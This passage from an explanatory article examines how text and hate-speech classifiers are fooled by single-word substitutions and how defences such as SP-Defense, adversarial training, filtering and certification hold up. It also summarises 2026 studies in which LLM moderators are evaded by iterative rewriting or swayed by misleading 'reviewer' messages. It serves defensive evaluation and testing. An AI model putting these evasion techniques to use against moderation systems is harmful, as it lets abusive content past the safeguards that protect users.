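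The remaining replacements use words typical of a different category. A word qualifies if it is more than e (about 2.7) times as frequent in another category as in the sentence's own. In Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, "gay" was more than ten times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so it would qualify for use in harmless comments. The classifier would then train on more harmless comments containing the word, much as it did when Dixon and colleagues added Wikipedia passages. These replacements can also include words missing from the classifier's vocabulary, which the other two methods cannot insert.

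The table shows how often the one-word attack succeeded before and after retraining. "Random" means random replacement alone, and A2T is an older method that trains on synonym swaps.

| Dataset | Classifier | No retraining | Random | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | BERT | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% |
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa | 86.1% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
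| Film reviews | BERT | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 85.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 26.9% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 68.1% | 67.2% | 68.7% | 70.8% |
| News topics | BERT | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% |
| News topics | DistilBERT | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
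| News topics | RoBERTa | 78.7% | 58.8% | 53.6% | 14.9% |

SP-Defense did far better than random replacement on hate speech, so the gradient-chosen and category-typical words probably account for most of the gain. Out of every 1,000 hate-speech test texts, the original BERT classifier still labelled 75 correctly after the attack, compared with about 334 for the retrained BERT and about 629 for the retrained RoBERTa.

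The method failed in two of the twelve cases. On SST-2, RoBERTa became slightly easier to fool. On film reviews, DistilBERT didn't improve, although its starting figure was unusually low and the other two methods made it much worse.

In a press article, Chandler reports that attacks in some tests succeeded 66% of the time against competing methods and 33.7% of the time against SP-Defense, while the difference in other applications was as little as 2%. The 66% and 33.7% are both for BERT on news topics, and the 66% is the rate after retraining with random replacements. Without any retraining, the rate was 82.7%, so the improvement over an unprotected classifier was larger than the one Chandler reports. On hate speech, almost two thirds of attacks still succeeded against BERT with SP-Defense.

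#### Robust on old texts, less so on new ones

After SP-Defense, DistilBERT's ρ on film reviews was 99.8% for the training texts but 79.6% for the test texts. An average word could therefore flip the classifier's label on 0.2% of the reviews it had trained on and about 20% of new ones. The gap was nearly the same for BERT. A platform that checked its retrained classifier only on its training posts would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

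Retraining did not make ρ better at predicting the attack's success rate. The retrained BERT and RoBERTa hate-speech classifiers had similar ρ values on the test data, 92.5% and 91.5%. The attack succeeded half as often against RoBERTa, even though its ρ was slightly lower.

#### Did the attack use up-to-date words?

The success rates after retraining mean little if the attack relied on words that had worked on the old classifier. Xu and colleagues probably drew up a new list of 50 words for each retrained classifier, though the paper doesn't state this outright. They measured ρ again each time, and the same calculation gives each word's κ. The attack's success against DistilBERT on film reviews also rose by 19 points after random retraining, which would be surprising with an outdated list.

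If the lists were new, the table shows what an attacker could do after examining the retrained classifier. An attacker with a leaked list from before the retraining would probably be less successful.

#### The cost in time and accuracy

SP-Defense took 1.1 to 1.4 hours of extra training for BERT, depending on the dataset, compared with 3.5 to 15 hours for A2T. It does not increase the time needed to classify a post.

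Accuracy on unaltered texts changed by +0.6 to −1.4 points. All three hate-speech classifiers lost accuracy, though Xu and colleagues call the effect small. RoBERTa lost the most, falling from 94.3% to 92.9%, which raised its errors on ordinary texts by about a quarter. Across a million posts on a live site, the same drop would mean 14,000 more mistakes. In the earlier example, also of a million posts, the effective word let only 270 extra hateful posts through. A platform that rarely faces deliberate edits could easily lose more than it gains, unless adjusting the threshold recovers some of the lost accuracy.

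### Edits that the retraining did not cover

A writer trying to fool a classifier can change more than one word. CLARE, which can make several edits, fooled the original BERT hate-speech classifier on 83.6% of texts and the retrained one on 75.6%. Its one-word success rate fell much further, from 49.0% to 25.2%. Similarly, TextFooler's overall rate barely moved (57.2% to 55.8%), while its one-word rate fell from 33.9% to 14.4%. In many cases, SP-Defense seems to have made the attacker change a second word.

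A2T tries to prepare a classifier for larger edits. In each round of training, it attacks the classifier as it then stands, replacing words with close synonyms, and adds the results to the training data. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, tested the retrained classifiers with A2T's own attack and with others. These are the success rates for BERT:

| Reviews | A2T attack: before | A2T attack: after | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after |
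|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 42.9% | 12.7% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| Short film reviews | 20.9% | 13.2% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 25.4% | 11.5% | 55.9% | 57.9% |

The classifiers became more resistant to the kind of edit they were trained on. Against TextFooler, which allows looser synonyms, they improved on long film reviews but barely on short ones, which are closer in length to social media posts.

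Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained classifier on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the original one. It labelled 94.0% of the altered long film reviews correctly, but when TextFooler attacked the retrained classifier itself, the attack succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. For short reviews, the retrained classifier labelled 57.6% of the altered texts correctly, and a new attack succeeded 90.6% of the time. Retraining can thus stop many known edits from working, but attackers can still find many new ones. It is therefore much more reassuring when an insider has leaked a list of words and then left than when the insider still has access.

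#### Training a classifier to ignore real changes

Retraining on altered sentences assumes that the old label still fits. If random replacement changes "idiot" to "optimist" in the stadium comment but the toxic label stays, the classifier learns to flag harmless text. The gradient-based method may cause this error more often, because the swap that most reduces an abusive sentence's score may well be the one that removes the abuse. Inserting category-typical words can cause the opposite error. Adding an identity term to a harmless sentence produces a useful training example, but adding a slur teaches the classifier to accept slurs.

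The A2T experiments suggest that replacing words can reduce accuracy when the replacements change a sentence's meaning. When Yoo and Qi used a language model to propose replacements, the new words fitted the sentence but didn't always preserve its meaning, and BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 85.4% to 83.8%. With synonyms, accuracy rose slightly from the same baseline, to 85.6%.

Chen and colleagues had already found that training against synonym swaps made a model more likely to miss real changes in meaning. Xu and colleagues do not report testing SP-Defense for this problem, so some of its apparent robustness may come from the retrained classifiers responding too little to any changed word. Testers could check this by running the classifiers on contrast sets, in which small edits change the correct label.

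### Cleaning up posts before classification

Some methods change the text rather than the classifier. An existing defence called perplexity filtering removes improbable words. A language model calculates the perplexity of the whole post and then of the post without each word in turn. If deleting a word makes the text much more predictable, the filter removes it before the classifier sees the post. Xu and colleagues object that this slows down every classification. A 30-word post would need 31 runs of the language model as well as one of the classifier.

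A filter that deletes words works best when the writer has added one. If someone puts "Linux" in the middle of an insult, deleting "Linux" restores the original. The filter is less useful when the writer has replaced a word, because it can remove the new word but can't bring back the old one.

A filter also misses fluent edits. The one-word attack selects from up to 50 successful versions of a text and heavily favours the most fluent. A 3% rise in perplexity lowers a version's ranking as much as a drop from perfect similarity to the 0.8 minimum. Human raters gave the edited film reviews 3.48 out of 5 for fluency, between "some grammar errors" and "few grammar errors". Many genuine posts would probably score no better, so a filter strict enough to catch these edits would also delete slang, rare names and dialect words from harmless posts.

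Another approach replaces every word in a group of synonyms with a shared code before classification. Swapping one word in the group for another then can't change the verdict, because the classifier's input stays the same. The method doesn't protect against other swaps, such as the one that inserts "Linux", which isn't a synonym of the word it replaces.

Grouping words is also risky in hate-speech detection, where the choice between near-synonyms can determine the label. If a slur and the neutral name for the same group get the same code, the classifier can no longer distinguish an insult from a neutral mention.

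Xu's 2023 thesis describes a more flexible method, which uses gradients to find the words that most affect the classifier's output and a language model to replace them. This improved robustness without retraining, and it could neutralise a misleading word that an attacker inserted. But the most important word in a hateful post may be a slur, and replacing it could make the post look harmless.

### What a guarantee covers

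A failed attack doesn't show that a classifier has no weakness. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to prove that no combination of listed replacements can make a classifier mislabel a particular text. Each word can have up to eight similar words as replacements, so a typical film review in the paper's data has about 10³¹ possible versions, too many to check one by one.

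Their method calculates a range that must contain the result for every version. Suppose a simple classifier adds up word weights. In the stadium comment, "idiot" contributes 1.4, "vote" contributes 0.1, and the other words contribute −0.5 in total, so z is 1.0. If the listed replacements for "idiot" have weights from 1.0 to 1.7, those for "vote" range from −0.2 to 0.3, and the other words can't change, then

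lowest z = 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3
highest z = 1.7 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.5

Every version scores between 0.57 and 0.82, so the platform will flag all of them if its threshold is 0.5, but might miss some at 0.7.

In a neural network, the method starts with a range for each number in a word's embedding and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer. These ranges also include combinations of numbers that don't belong to any real word, so they can be wider than necessary. A text may therefore fail to get a certificate even though no listed replacement can change its classification.

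To make certificates easier to obtain, Jia and colleagues trained their classifiers on a mixture of two goals:

(1 − λ) × ordinary error + λ × upper limit on the worst-case error

Raising λ, which lies between 0 and 1, gives more weight to the worst case and less to ordinary accuracy. On film reviews, the resulting models were 75% accurate when an attack chose the replacements, compared with 8% for normally trained models and 35% for models trained on additional altered reviews. These were older, smaller networks than BERT, and Yang and colleagues note that such methods are hard to scale up to large networks.

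Limiting changes to one word makes the problem much easier. Yang and colleagues point out that software can try every allowed version when the number of changes is fixed. A post with m replaceable words and v alternatives for each has m × v one-word versions, so 40 words with eight alternatives each give 320. Allowing exactly two changes gives 49,920 versions, and exactly three gives about 5 million. At roughly 1,500 versions a second, the speed of the film-review measurements, these checks would take 0.2 seconds, 33 seconds and 56 minutes respectively. The one-word check works on BERT or any other classifier that gives consistent answers, and it needs only black-box access.

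Neither kind of certificate covers added words, deleted words, misspellings or replacements outside the list. If the list contains a bad synonym, the certificate covers a change that it perhaps shouldn't. For a new post without a human label, the check can show only that the classifier's verdict, which may be wrong, stays the same.

### Do language models resist single-word changes better?

The identity-term tests described earlier suggest that a language model applying a written policy may do better than a fine-tuned classifier, at least for identity terms. However, Xu found in 2023 that prompt-based classifiers, in which a language model gets the task as part of its input, were also vulnerable to attack, though newer models may differ.

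Two larger experiments from 2026 show that language models can be poor moderators under pressure, although neither tests single-word changes. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied repeated rewriting, starting with 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. The posts covered abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising. Over twelve rounds, a language model rewrote groups of similar posts, the moderator under test judged the results, and the rewriting model revised its approach. A rewrite counted as a success only if it passed moderation and another model judged that its harmful intent was still recognisable.

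On average, 80.3% of rewrites succeeded against seven leading language models, ranging from 73.0% to 88.8% by model. Six smaller models did worse, with an average of 91.2% of rewrites succeeding against them. Three of those six had received extra training on real moderation data, but it made little difference.

These rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because every post in the collection had already got past a platform's moderation. Rewriting can also change the whole text, so the rates don't measure how many posts would get through after one changed word. Jian and colleagues didn't run the same test on a BERT-type classifier, so it is unclear whether the older models would have done better or worse.

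*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) left the posts unchanged and added misleading instructions. A language model judged whether a post was hateful, then judged it again after receiving a message, supposedly from a human reviewer, that argued for the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on SBIC, the collection of posts that often rely on stereotypes.

| Model | First judgment | After simple disagreement | After the most effective message |
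|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 began with almost the same accuracy, but Gemini's fell twice as much under the most effective message. A platform can therefore learn little from ordinary accuracy about this weakness or about vulnerability to single-word changes.

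Most of the models were more easily misled into labeling harmless posts hateful than into labeling hateful posts harmless. Under the most effective message, Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 30.3% on harmless posts, but only from 65.0% to 59.8% on hateful ones. At least one model, Llama-3.1-8B, had the opposite tendency. Instructions to reason explicitly or to be wary of misleading feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

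Someone writing a post normally can't send the moderator such messages, but a dishonest reviewer could. Ordinary users could too if a platform passed their appeals to the model without safeguards.

None of these experiments measures κ or ρ for a language model, so they don't show whether language models resist single-word changes better than fine-tuned classifiers. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same posts with the same human-checked edits. It would also require running the unedited posts several times, because a language model's verdict on the same post can vary by chance. If 3% of verdicts changed between runs without an edit and 5% changed with one, the edit would account for only about two percentage points.

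Estimating κ for a whole vocabulary would take a lot of computation. The shortcut used for BERT needs gradients and about 12 million runs for 1,000 film reviews, which would take 139 days at one second per run without parallel processing. A more realistic test would try 50 suspected words in every position of 200 posts, each 30 words long. That would take 300,000 runs, or about three and a half days at the same speed.

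### Testing each release

A platform can test any model on single-word changes before each release. The test set should include posts that were not in the training data, because the retrained classifiers were much more robust on texts they had been trained on. Human readers should label each post before and after the edit without seeing the classifier's output. The set should also include edits that change the correct label, because otherwise a classifier could pass by always giving the same label before and after an edit.

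| Edit | Correct response | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a neutral word in a hateful post | keep flagging it | under-moderation |
| Add "friend" to an insult | keep flagging it | under-moderation |
| Replace "gay" with "straight" in "Being gay is great" | keep passing it | over-moderation |
| Replace "idiot" with "optimist" in the stadium comment | stop flagging it | over-moderation |
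| Replace "hurtful" with "accurate" in a reply that condemns hate speech | start flagging it | under-moderation |

Testers should use the platform's real thresholds and record whether the platform would remove, review or leave up each edited post. They should also report flips from hateful to harmless separately from flips in the other direction, because retraining can reduce one while increasing the other.

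Random edits are a cheap way to estimate accidental errors. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of edited versions needed:

N > ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the acceptable margin of error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For a margin of five percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, 738 random versions are enough. But random edits can make a classifier look safer than it is. In the same study, attacks fooled BERT on at least 89.7% of long film reviews by changing an average of 4.5 words, even though random replacements rarely changed its verdict on most reviews.

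Testers therefore also need to search for harmful edits. Trying all 320 listed one-word changes to each of 10,000 posts would take about 36 minutes at 1,500 versions a second, and would find flips caused by near-synonyms. To find words like "Linux", testers would also have to estimate κ. They would then need to keep the resulting list away from staff who don't need it.

#### Results for each target group

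Average flip rates, like average false-positive rates, can hide a much higher rate for posts about one group, so testers should report the rates for each group separately. Researchers often leave out such breakdowns. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies, of which only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

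Each group needs enough test posts for a reliable comparison. At a flip rate of 10%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way with 50 posts and about three with 400. A platform could then refuse to release a classifier if the flip rate for any group exceeded a limit set in advance, even if the average had improved.

#### Repeating the tests after an update

After an update, testers should rerun the old edits and also search for new ones, since the A2T classifier labelled most of the old edits to long film reviews correctly but failed against most new attacks.

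Changing the threshold also requires a new test, even if the model stays the same, and so does changing the policy text that a language model applies. To know when a retest is due, customers of an outside service can request a fixed model version or rescore control texts, as described earlier.
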